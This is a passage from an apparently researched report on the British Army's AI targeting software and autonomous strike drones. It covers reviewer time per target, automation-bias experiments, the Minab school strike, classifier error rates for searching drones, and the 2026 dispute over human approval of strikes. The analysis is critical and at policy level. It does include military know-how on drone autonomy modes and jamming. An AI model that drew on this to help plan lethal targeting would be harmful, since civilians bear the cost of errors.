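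None of this specifies what the person in the loop must check before approving a target. Computer Weekly asked the Ministry of Defence what it was doing to prevent its use of AI from causing more civilian casualties, but received no reply.

### Two minutes or twelve seconds

If software at a hypothetical headquarters proposed 120 targets an hour and four officers split the reviews equally, each officer would have two minutes per target. If better sensors and software raised the number of proposals to 1,200 an hour, each officer would have 12 seconds per target. To get back to two minutes, the Army would need 40 reviewers at a time, and several times that many to cover day and night.

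In two minutes, an officer can look at the drone's picture of the guns, find the farmhouse on the map and read the damage estimate, but she probably can't get images of the farmhouse from another drone. In 12 seconds, she can read the label and the score and press a button.

If an officer stops for ten minutes to ask about a farmhouse on her target list, five more targets arrive at the slower rate and 50 at the faster rate. An officer who is already behind will learn not to ask such questions, because each one adds to her backlog.

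The average sometimes overstates the problem. Deciding to strike a column of tanks on an empty road takes little thought, and an officer can treat four guns in one wood as a single decision. A commander can also limit the number of proposals or add staff. War on the Rocks calculates that the 1,000 strikes widely reported for the first day of the American war with Iran left about 86 seconds for each decision. That assumes one team made all the decisions in turn, whereas ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per decision.

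But militaries buy such software partly to reduce staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites an American example in which 20 people using Maven, the US targeting system, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed over 2,000 support staff. If the Army makes similar staff cuts, it will have few people to review the extra targets.

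In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. War on the Rocks gives the example of an enemy commander who could lawfully be killed but is in secret ceasefire talks. Software can estimate the bomb's blast in seconds, but a person who knows something about the talks has to decide whether the strike is worth it, and is unlikely to do that in 12 seconds.

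### Do trained people accept bad advice?

Even an officer with enough time may simply agree with the software. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. People may follow a machine's bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Kahn and colleagues tested the first kind of error on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants judged whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch. The researchers described the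 adviser as either an AI or a human analyst.

In the easier rounds, a careful person could see the right answer without help. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all the easier trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers counted only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as knowledge of AI and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

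Military training may explain some of the difference, but the public took the test three years earlier, so the cadets' greater familiarity with AI may partly reflect the date. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether that adviser was an AI or a person. If the Army tells its staff that ASGARD is thoroughly tested, they will probably defer to it more, which is reasonable only if the tests resembled the battle.

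Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials suggests that the researchers included people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. But distrust can kill people. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down.

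The experiment probably understates the risk of automation bias in a headquarters. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer using ASGARD may see the software's label first and never form her own view. The cadets' AI adviser was also often wrong, which gave them reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate, so staff may find it harder to notice ASGARD's rare mistakes as the system improves. The experiment also couldn't test the second kind of automation bias, such as failing to consider the farmhouse because the software had not flagged it.

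However, experience with the task seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that did find bias in experts doing their real jobs found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used paid online participants with no stake in the answer.

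A trained targeting officer is therefore likely to do better than a student on the internet, but the West Point results don't measure her error rate. She works in a team, often tired, and under pressure from a commander who wants the guns destroyed. Seven to ten seconds were enough for the cadets to compare three features of an aircraft with a guide, which is a much simpler task than judging proportionality. The Army could measure the problem directly by feeding false targets into ASGARD during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers approve when they have two minutes and when they have 12 seconds.

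### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most public information about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

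The clearest failure was outdated targeting data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as military. Commercial satellite images show the school walled off by 2017, with a football pitch and play markings visible in 2018. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a program that wasn't linked to the targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years without correcting the entry.

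The planners then ran short of time. Drone Wars UK quotes Bloomberg's finding that staff had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut the civilian harm prevention team at the responsible headquarters from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school. Such a review had become routine, though it was not compulsory, and it might not have caught the mistake.

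There is less evidence about the role of AI. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed in March that his forces used advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data in the war. According to the unnamed officials, staff entered the wrongly classified site into Maven along with other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. They also said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody has confirmed that AI selected the school. The database entry was wrong long before the war, so the strike is poor evidence that an image classifier mistook a school for a naval base.

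The officials said that some people relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though they could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a different account, in which CNN's sources said that the targeting systems did flag some records as out of date and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway, for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since Maven and the databases are separate systems. Some staff may have relied on Maven to flag problems while some commanders ignored warnings from another system.

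A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The experts found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They thought the Americans had known of a substantial risk of striking a civilian building and had acted recklessly, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. The US government rejects the report.

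The compressed schedule took away the last good chance to find the mistake at Minab, but that doesn't prove speed caused it, because people had also missed it in the years when they had plenty of time. A reviewer with only 12 seconds would have had to trust the database, while an hour would have been enough to look at a recent satellite picture.

ASGARD mostly deals with a different kind of target from the one in the Minab case. A drone can check whether guns are still in a wood, so an outdated database entry is less likely to mislead anyone about them. The farmhouse is closer to the Minab case, because a database may still list it as empty after a family has moved back in. An officer who approved the strike quickly would then repeat the Minab mistake.

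### Does faster targeting kill more civilians?

Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, argues that speeding up targeting decisions "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". The group reasons that AI lets a force strike 1,000 targets in a day, so even a 1% failure rate could cause ten incidents of civilian harm a day.

More strikes would not inevitably mean more mistaken strikes. If ASGARD allowed the Army to make ten times as many strikes, the share that are mistaken would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. That would be hard to achieve when the people reviewing the software's output may have less time than before, but it is possible. The total also depends on what the strikes replace. One accurate rocket fired at enemy guns may be safer for nearby civilians than an hour of shelling the area.

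The Army argues that better information leads to better strikes. In the investment plan, ministers wrote that Ukraine had shown that AI provides "greater accuracy". An officer who can compare radar, video and intercepted signals on one screen is less likely to mistake a tractor for a gun, and may need fewer shells to hit the target. This is plausible for each strike, but ministers offered no figures on civilian deaths to support it, and their stated goal is to make the Army ten times more lethal, which presumably means many more strikes.

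War on the Rocks makes a better case for the technology, proposing that AI be used to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Software could compare the age of the farmhouse's database entry with this morning's video in well under 12 seconds. A person familiar with the checking function that Palantir added to Maven after Minab told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the evidence is one anonymous account of a company's own product.

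Campaigners also cite Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, that threshold did more harm than the software's speed, and just as many people might have died if the software had been slower and the threshold the same.

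Settling the argument for Britain would require counting the civilians killed in British strikes before and after ASGARD. Such a count is difficult even where the law requires one, as in the United States. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, and it confirmed 153 deaths in 2025, all from strikes on Yemen, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, had estimated at least 258 deaths in the same campaign. The Pentagon had visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses, and it was still assessing 15 other incidents.

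Britain may not be able to make even this comparison. In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. ASGARD could log who approved a strike and how long they took, and a drone could count the targets destroyed, but neither record would show whether the strike harmed civilians. Unless the ministry also investigates civilian harm and publishes its findings, neither the Army nor its critics will be able to show from British strikes that they are right.

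## Expendable and armed autonomous drones

An officer can approve an ASGARD strike because the software can wait for her decision, but a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive one. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether it then aborts, continues towards a target she has already chosen, or selects one itself. The problem is worst for cheap drones, which the Army wants in large numbers. The UK government's investment plan divides the Army's future equipment into "survivable" crewed systems, "attritable" drones that survive repeated missions, and "consumable" weapons such as one-way strike drones, rockets and shells.

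### What the money buys

Ministers have allocated about £1.1bn up to 2030 to four programmes for armed or expendable drones. This is a little over a fifth of the £5bn for autonomous systems. Two smaller budgets include money for swarms.

| Programme | Funding to 2030 | What is public about how it selects targets |
|---|---|---|
| Land Lethality Pipeline: cheap expendable drones and other weapons for the Army, commandos and special forces | £400m | No details |
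| One-way attack drones for all three services | At least £210m | One model, Nyan, flies to a target that people program before launch |
| Project NYX: up to 24 armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters | £220m | People make all decisions that lead to the use of weapons |
| Autonomous combat aircraft to fly with crewed jets | £300m to start the programme | No details |
| AI-enabled swarms under Taskforce RAID | Part of £100m | No details |
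| Payloads that aircraft launch in flight, including swarms of small drones | £50m | No details |

Nyan is a small jet-powered drone from Callen-Lenz, which BAE Systems owns. The Royal Navy (2026) launched one from a trials ship off the south coast and described it as an "autonomous drone", pre-programmed "to fly to a specific target". "Autonomous" here means only that the drone flies itself. People choose the target before launch, as they do for a cruise missile.

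*One-way effector drone trialed by UK Armed Forces* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the Army had also tested Nyan in Estonia in May. The drone had already been used in combat in Ukraine, according to *BAE's Nyan One-Way Effector To Join British Army After Ukraine Debut* (Osborne). *Callen-Lenz lauds battlefield success of Nyan OWE* (Jennings) reported the Callen-Lenz chief executive's claim that customers had received "thousands", while TWZ's *Royal Navy’s Sea Launch Of Combat-Proven Nyan Kamikaze Drone* reports his production figure as more than 1,000. Britain's own orders look small so far. Shephard Media's *Further investments in OWE and launchers to boost British Army deep fires* records a £5.9m contract for Nyan and another of the same size for launchers, which the Army had tested with the DART 250.

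Nothing public suggests that Nyan can search for a target. But BAE Systems writes on its product page, *Nyan*, that software is increasingly where "the operational advantage sits". A software update could change how such a drone finds its target without any change visible to outsiders.

In January 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Futuristic helicopter drones programme advances as British based companies selected* presented NYX as a chance for industry to "shape future of autonomous weapons systems", a term that ministers refuse to define. The drones would work on the principle of "command rather than control". For example, an Apache crew might tell a drone to watch a road, and its AI would work out how to do so within the limits of the mission.

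Officials were more specific after they cut the field from seven companies to four. In the Ministry of Defence's *British-based firms lead the way for Apache helicopter support drones*, they called the drones "fully autonomous" but promised that people would continue to make "all decisions which result in the use of weapons". This is the firmest public promise about human control in any of these programmes, and it goes further than the 2022 policy, which would accept preset limits instead. It still leaves a gap, because an officer who sends out a drone with permission to attack any gun in an area has also made a decision that results in the use of a weapon. The term "fully autonomous" is also confusing, because in weapons policy it describes something Britain has no intention of developing, while here it describes a drone that flies without a pilot. The ministry planned to choose up to two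 of the four designs in autumn 2026 and to field a working version by 2030.

Much less is public about the cheapest weapons. The UK government press release on the plan mentions loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target or an operator gives them one, but ministers have not said which kind they will buy. The £400m includes an extra £50m over 12 months for Project Rapstone, the Army's scheme for getting new equipment to soldiers within 24 months. The extra money will buy first-person-view drones and interceptors, which attack other drones. Rapstone also buys drones that aren't weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026) lists 1,025 small drones, of which 915 are for reconnaissance and 110 for training.

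The autonomous combat aircraft are further off. Luke Pollard, the defence minister, announced in July that they would be called StormFighter, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Ministers want a demonstrator flying by 2030 and autonomous aircraft for every combat squadron in the following years. These would carry extra missiles and fly far ahead of the crewed jets. The ministry has not made public whether a pilot will approve each missile, and it may not have decided yet.

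Taskforce RAID may produce results sooner, because it works in sprints of six to nine months. Its £100m must also fund AI in planning, intelligence and electronic warfare, and ministers have not published how much of it is for swarms.

### Why a drone might have to act alone

A first-person-view drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency, and if the noise is much stronger than the pilot's signal, the drone can't pick out the commands. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres behind the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres ahead of it, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most. It also fails when the drone drops behind trees or a hill, even without jamming.

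The Army is planning for such failures. In the tender for ASGARD software, quoted by Drone Wars UK, officials asked for computing that works with "limited or intermittent connectivity" and called it essential for "autonomous operations at the edge", meaning on or near the weapon.

Using many drones at once also reduces the time a person has to approve each target. A pilot can fly only one first-person-view drone at a time, so 50 drones need 50 pilots. Software can take over the flying and leave one operator to approve the targets. But if all 50 drones find a target within the same five minutes, the operator has six seconds for each. Spreading the attacks over an hour would allow 72 seconds for each, but the enemy could then shoot the drones down one by one, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons for using a swarm.

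Radios that resist jamming can cost far more than the drone itself. For example, if a drone costs £500 and a jam-resistant radio costs £10,000, £1.05m buys 2,100 drones with ordinary radios or 100 with jam-resistant ones. If the Army instead adds a £300 computer that can recognise vehicles, it can buy more than 1,300. This gives an army that wants large numbers of drones a strong incentive to choose the computer.

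Each of these problems has workarounds. Ukrainian and Russian forces already use fibre-optic cables and lock-on software. A larger drone with a good radio can also fly high above the jammer and relay signals to dozens of cheap drones, which spreads its cost across them. The enemy will try to shoot down the relay drone but must find it first.

The pressure also depends on the target. A drone that attacks a bridge or a fuel depot needs no link, because the target will still be there when it arrives. Nyan's range is about 80 nautical miles, or 150 kilometres, according to Navy Leaders' *First jet-powered strike drone launched from Royal Navy vessel*, and similar drones cruise at just over 250 miles an hour. A flight to full range would take about 22 minutes. A gun battery can move in that time, so to hit one at that distance, somebody has to send the drone a new position on the way or let it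 search when it gets there.

The case for letting a drone choose its own target, based on jamming, numbers and cost, is therefore strongest when the drone is cheap and the target is moving and beyond the reach of a cable. Britain could buy some weapons of this kind through the Land Lethality Pipeline. NYX is different. Its budget works out at about £9m for each of 24 drones, including development, which should be enough for a good radio, and the Apache crew will often be close by, so a human decision is relatively easy to provide. Ministers have promised one for NYX but have made no such public promise for the cheap drones, where it is hardest to provide.

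### One drone, three designs

Software can greatly change how much control people have over a drone, even when the airframe, camera and warhead stay the same. Suppose the Army wants to attack the four guns in the wood with a small drone and expects the enemy to jam it.

Engineers could build a lock-on drone that a pilot would fly until the camera showed a gun. The pilot would mark the gun, and the software would keep it in the centre of the picture until the drone hit it. Neros, an American company that has opened a site in Swindon, says its Archer drone can fly itself to an "operator-selected target" when communications fail. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the company, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026).

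With a lock-on drone, a person chooses the target while looking at it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from a gun hits it 18 seconds later. The gunner could surrender in that time, as he could while a shell is in the air. The lock-on drone easily meets the 2022 standard. The standard may not apply to it, because the policy covers weapons that identify and select targets as well as attack them.

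Designers still have to decide what the drone does if it loses sight of the gun, for example because the gun drives behind a barn. The drone could dive at the place where it last saw the gun, or crash harmlessly in a field. It could also look for another object that resembles the gun, but then it would be selecting targets itself, and it may select a tractor by mistake.

A limited-search drone chooses its own target from the start, but only within preset limits like those the officer set earlier: three kilometres by two, twenty minutes, and self-propelled guns only. It can also meet the standard, because the ministry accepts such limits as human involvement. Her colleague's version, which covers 2,400 square kilometres for six hours, can meet it too, unless someone in the ministry or a military lawyer judges the limits inappropriate. Drone Wars UK calls the standard "vague to the point of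 meaninglessness". That goes too far for the lock-on drone, which clearly passes, but it is a fair complaint about the limited-search drone, because whether that drone passes depends on the size of its limits.

An unlimited-search drone takes off with a general instruction to attack military vehicles and flies until it finds one or runs out of power. Nobody has chosen a place or time for the attack, and nobody is watching, so this design fails the standard.

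A limit on a drone counts as human control only if the person who sets it knows something about the people and vehicles inside it. Battery life limits every drone, but a battery's designer does not choose its capacity with a particular place in mind. A drone that flies for 20 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour can reach any point within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres.

The standard therefore excludes drones that search without limits, but no published figure separates them from those with very loose limits. The two kinds could be identical machines with different settings.

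### Weapons that already choose

Britain has for decades used weapons that choose their own targets, so supporters of the new drones can reasonably ask how the drones are different. The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun is one such weapon, but the Brimstone missile, which the RAF has used since 2005, is more like the limited-search drone.

In Brimstone's original mode, the crew chooses the type of target and fires the missile towards an area where enemy armour has been found, but does not choose the individual vehicle. A small radar in the missile's nose scans the ground and compares the echoes with those typical of armoured vehicles, and the missile attacks a vehicle that matches. The crew can program it to ignore everything before a certain point, so that it passes safely over friendly troops. If it finds no target, it destroys itself.

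| | Phalanx in automatic mode | Brimstone in radar mode | Limited-search drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide | When to switch it on | Where it searches and for what type of target | Where it searches, for what, and for how long |
| Delay between that decision and the attack | Possibly hours, but the crew stay on watch | About a minute | 20 minutes or six hours in the examples here |
| Can anyone stop it? | Yes, in the few seconds available | No | Not if the enemy has jammed the link |
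| How it recognises a target | Speed and course | Radar echo | Usually a camera image |

Phalanx is a weak precedent for a drone over farmland, because few civilian objects fly fast and straight at a warship. Even so, in 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer mistakenly shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. The two crew members ejected and survived.

Brimstone is a stronger precedent because it shows that Britain accepted twenty years ago that a weapon may choose which vehicle to hit within an area people have chosen. The drone might even be better at choosing, since a camera can capture details that a radar echo doesn't contain.

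However, Brimstone searches for seconds, soon after somebody has seen tanks in the area. Few civilians can drive into the area within a minute without the crew knowing, whereas the whole population may have moved within six hours. Brimstone is also expensive and an aircraft carries only a limited number, so commanders have a strong reason to save it for places where they are confident of finding tanks. If a drone costs a few hundred pounds, they can afford to send it where they only suspect there are tanks.

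The original Brimstone missile could choose its own targets. The RAF later bought a version that can also follow a laser, which lets a person mark the exact target, largely because crews in Afghanistan had to hit one particular vehicle with civilians nearby. This history supports the ministry's view that human control should depend on context. It also suggests that a drone for use near civilians should have a lock-on mode, whatever else it can do.

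### How often would it hit the wrong vehicle?

A drone's search area affects both how many vehicles the drone sees and how far anyone can trust its choice, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose the officer's colleague sends out enough drones to search his 60-by-40-kilometre box, which contains 50 military vehicles and 950 civilian cars, vans and tractors. The classifier flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. If the drones look at every vehicle once and attack everything they flag, they will on average attack 47.5 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones, so about 29% of the attacks will be on civilian vehicles.

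An error rate of 2% leads to such a bad result because there are so many more civilian vehicles to be wrong about. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *s* the share of those that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of the others that it flags by mistake, then

share of attacks on the wrong vehicle = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

Here *p* is 0.05, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.02. A one-way drone can attack only once, but if it dives at the first vehicle it flags, there is still a 29% chance that the vehicle is civilian.

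Suppose the officer sends the same drones to the wood with her tighter limits. Analysts have found the battery there, with its four guns and six supply and command vehicles. To keep the comparison simple, the drones can attack any military vehicle. Thirty civilian vehicles an hour pass on the road, so ten go by in her twenty minutes.

| Search | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
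|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large area | 50 | 950 | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| Small area, 20 minutes | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Small area, six hours | 10 | 180 | 9.5 | 3.6 | 27% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. Tight limits on both area and time cut the share of wrong attacks from 29% to 2%. If the officer keeps the small area but lets the drones search for six hours, another 170 civilian vehicles drive past and nearly all of this benefit disappears. If the battery leaves before the drones arrive, every vehicle they attack will be the wrong one.

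A small area helps only if there is good reason to think the enemy is in it. A box of the same size in a random part of the colleague's territory would contain two or three vehicles on average, with the same mix of military and civilian vehicles. The drones would make fewer attacks there, but 29% of those attacks would still be wrong. The improvement comes from the analysts who found the battery, and the limits keep the drones in the area where they found it.

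Limiting the type of target reduces the share of mistaken attacks by less than it reduces the classifier's error rate, because it also leaves fewer correct targets to find. A self-propelled gun looks less like a civilian vehicle than an army lorry does, so suppose that a classifier for guns alone wrongly flags only 0.2% of other vehicles, a tenth of the earlier rate. If only ten of the 50 military vehicles in the large area are guns, about 17% of the attacks would still hit civilian vehicles.

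Real classifiers will often do worse in war than in tests because of mud, smoke, snow and camouflage. If the false alarm rate in the large area rises from 2% to 5%, half of all attacks hit the wrong vehicle. Engineers can make the classifier stricter, but then it misses more guns. They can also make the drone look twice, but a tractor that resembles a gun in one picture will probably resemble one in the next. A second kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor, would help more but make the drone more expensive.

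A working link to an operator would greatly reduce wrong attacks in the large area. Suppose the operator sees a picture of each flagged vehicle, rejects nine in ten of the civilian ones and mistakenly rejects one in twenty of the military ones. The share of attacks that are wrong would fall from 29% to about 4%. In the officer's small area, where the share is only 2% without the check, it would prevent less than one wrong attack in five missions. This supports the ministry's view that tight limits can sometimes replace live supervision. But the figures cover only mistaken identity, and leave out the family in the farmhouse and the gunner with his hands up, whom an operator might notice and a vehicle classifier would not.

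A commander who knew that 29% of her attacks would hit civilian vehicles could hardly claim to have taken all feasible precautions. But to know that, she would need the classifier's error rates in similar terrain and an estimate of local traffic. The 2022 policy doesn't require either figure. JSP 936 makes project teams define the conditions in which a system may operate, so the teams could require both figures, but the public wouldn't see them.

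The limits also have to work under jamming. A drone usually gets its position from satellite signals, which are weak and easy to jam. If it loses them and its position estimate drifts by up to 500 metres in any direction, the officer's box of three kilometres by two effectively becomes four by three, which is twice the area and may include the next village. Jamming is a reason to use autonomous drones, but it can also weaken one of the main controls on them. Engineers can reduce the drift by matching the camera picture to a stored map, and the investment plan includes money for more resilient positioning and timing data. The time limit is less vulnerable to jamming because it needs only an onboard clock. A drone could also be programmed to stop attacking as soon as it can no longer determine its position.

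## The 2026 dispute over removing the human decision

When a drone loses its radio link, it must either abandon the attack or continue without a human operator. In late May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told a newspaper that Britain must be able to take the human out of the loop when it needs to. Five weeks later an aviation website wrongly reported that ministers had written such a change into the Defence Investment Plan. Carns's remark was closer to existing policy than the headlines suggested, but his reason, that Britain's enemies will not restrain themselves, could justify going much further than the policy allows.

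### The February review

The year's first official move came on 20 February, when the Ministry of Defence called for evidence on the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, quotes the scope as "safety-related and operational regulations" for development, testing, manufacture, integration and deployment.

Most of this concerns rules that delay drone companies, such as where they may fly a prototype and who certifies it as safe. Those rules don't affect who chooses a target in a war. The words "operational" and "deployment" could be read more broadly, and the ministry's very broad description of an autonomous system covers weapons as well as cargo drones. But the scope that techUK quotes doesn't mention targeting, rules of engagement or human involvement.

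The investment plan supports the narrower reading of the review, which looks like an attempt to get drones built, tested and fielded faster rather than to revise the rule on lethal force. In the plan, the UK government wrote that the Uncrewed Systems Centre, which leads on regulation, aims to establish "a regulatory pathway for defence innovation". In a passage on supply chains, ministers listed "relaxing regulatory burdens" among the lessons of Ukraine.

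Lighter rules could still affect human control indirectly. An officer who sets limits for a drone needs to know how often its classifier mistakes a tractor for a gun, and she can only learn that from testing. If the lighter rules led to fewer tests in mud and snow, she would have the same formal control but know less about how the drone would perform in those conditions.

### What Carns said in Riga

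Some senior people wanted to go beyond safety rules. In a London lecture in December 2025, a senior military official warned that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. In March, the ministry told companies in slides to expect human intervention "by exception".

"I always say there must be a human in the loop," Carns, a former Marine, told the paper after a drone industry summit in Riga, Latvia. He added that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries "won't care" about having one. He pointed out that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The Financial Times also reported that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional.

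Carns's speech at the summit was mostly about numbers, which the UK Defence Journal reports in *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit*. He said that 12,000 drones were in the air during 24 hours of one recent battle, and that Russia issued a million to the front in December and January. He estimated that one drone is worth 22 artillery rounds. Even if the true figure were half that, he said, 1,637 drones could do the work of 57 truckloads of shells and would fit into two trucks.

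These figures are a good argument for buying drones, but not for letting them choose their own targets. If an average flight lasts half an hour, 12,000 flights a day put about 250 drones in the air at any one time. Perhaps a thousand pilots working in shifts could fly them all, although a commander who wanted to launch most of the day's flights in the same hour would need far more. Carns himself asked his audience whether their countries had enough drone operators, which suggests he expected people to keep flying many of the drones.

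Carns told the Financial Times that his view was consistent with government policy, that Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons, and that "we'll stick to them". This appears to be the only official clarification of the remark, and Carns left the government about two weeks after making it.

### Did the remark depart from the 2022 policy?

The 2022 policy does not require that humans always choose the targets. The Financial Times nevertheless described the existing constraint as a principle that weapons should "always require humans to choose the targets", and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering lifting such requirements. Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reported that James Cartlidge avoided committing to such a requirement in 2023 when Theresa Villiers, a Conservative former cabinet minister, pressed him in the Commons.

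Carns's statement that there must always be a human in the loop is therefore stricter than British policy. What he went on to say about taking the human out could break the policy, depending on what he meant.

| What Carns could have meant | Example in the wood | Does the 2022 policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves each strike, but somebody watches and can stop it | An operator follows the drone's camera and can call it off | Yes, this is real-time supervision |
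| Nobody can step in after launch, but somebody has set tight limits | The officer's six square kilometres and twenty minutes | Yes, preset limits can be enough |
| Nobody can step in after launch, and the limits are loose | Her colleague's 2,400 square kilometres and six hours | Unclear, because the policy contains no figure |
| Nobody has set any limits | A drone hunts military vehicles until its battery runs out | No |

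Carns's example of missiles that fly forward and find their own targets fits the second row. It sounds like the original radar mode of Brimstone, which entered RAF service in 2005. If so, he was describing something a British missile has long been able to do, and he was right that it complies with the policy.

To make human involvement optional, as some officials wanted, ministers would have to change the 2022 policy, which says there "must be" context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. They would also have to explain the change abroad, because Britain's 2024 submission to the UN said of weapons without such involvement that "No state should develop or deploy such systems".

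The words "when required" are harder to assess, because Carns didn't say who would decide when it was required or on what grounds. The Financial Times understood him to mean exceptional circumstances. But in a war like Ukraine's, jamming is routine. Suppose an operator must approve every strike unless the link to the drone fails, and the enemy jams that link on six flights out of ten. Most attacks would then happen without approval, while ministers could still truthfully describe human approval as the rule. One remedy is to plan every flight as though the link will fail, and to give each drone limits that would be acceptable even if nobody could contact it again.

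Building the "ability" in peacetime has some merit, because engineers can test an autonomous mode properly and lawyers can review it before a war. Soldiers who improvise one in combat will have neither safeguard. But a commander who has such a mode will find it easy to switch on, and the policy gives no published threshold for doing so.

### The sentence that is not in the investment plan

MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, published *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) on 4 July, four days after ministers launched the investment plan. The article claimed that a line in the plan had changed British policy, and that at least some future weapons would make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. It called the line potentially "one of the most consequential in modern British defence policy" but did not quote it.

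Ministers discussed autonomy in most of the plan's chapters on military equipment, from mine-hunting to carrier aircraft, but did not state anywhere in the plan that a weapon would attack without a person's authorisation or unless a person stopped it.

The passage closest to the claim is about Proteus, an experimental uncrewed helicopter. The UK government wrote that Proteus had shown an ability to "perceive its environment, make decisions, and act independently". Its intended missions include hunting submarines, patrolling the seas and carrying supplies. The passage doesn't mention weapons, so these decisions are presumably about flying. In a passage on the Digital Targeting Web, ministers promised speed in "deciding how to degrade or destroy an identified target", but they didn't specify who or what would decide. The claim isn't among the points at the top of the UK government press release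 either.

MiGFlug lists the ministry and four news outlets as its sources without indicating which contained the sentence. The writer may have combined the plan's armed drones with the coverage of Carns's interview a month earlier. The article is unreliable on other points too. It suggests that the new drones may be the first British weapons to work without a person at the controls, which overlooks Brimstone and Phalanx. It also uses Project NYX as an example of the new spending but omits officials' promise that people will make all decisions that result in the use of weapons.

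However, the plan doesn't commit ministers to having a person authorise each strike either, nor does it repeat the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". Ministers also left out some programmes they considered too sensitive to publish. The plan therefore leaves the 2022 policy unchanged, and provides for buying cheap, expendable weapons without disclosing how autonomous they will be.

### New frameworks and a new government

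In the plan, ministers promised "clear policy frameworks" on "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI", which they called critical to keeping the trust of the forces and of society. They also promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI". They gave no dates, and the ministry does not appear to have published either framework by early December 2026.

The "Dependable AI" framework may be a revised version of JSP 936, the ministry's directive on AI, which already has those words in its title and was due for review by November. The framework on responsible use could matter more for weapons. Ministers could use it to set limits that the 2022 paper lacks, for example on whether a drone may search a town with nobody watching, or they could repeat the 2022 wording. The new strategic approach will presumably replace the 2022 AI strategy. The rule on human involvement is in a paper that the ministry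 published alongside that strategy, so officials will have to decide whether to keep, change or drop the rule.

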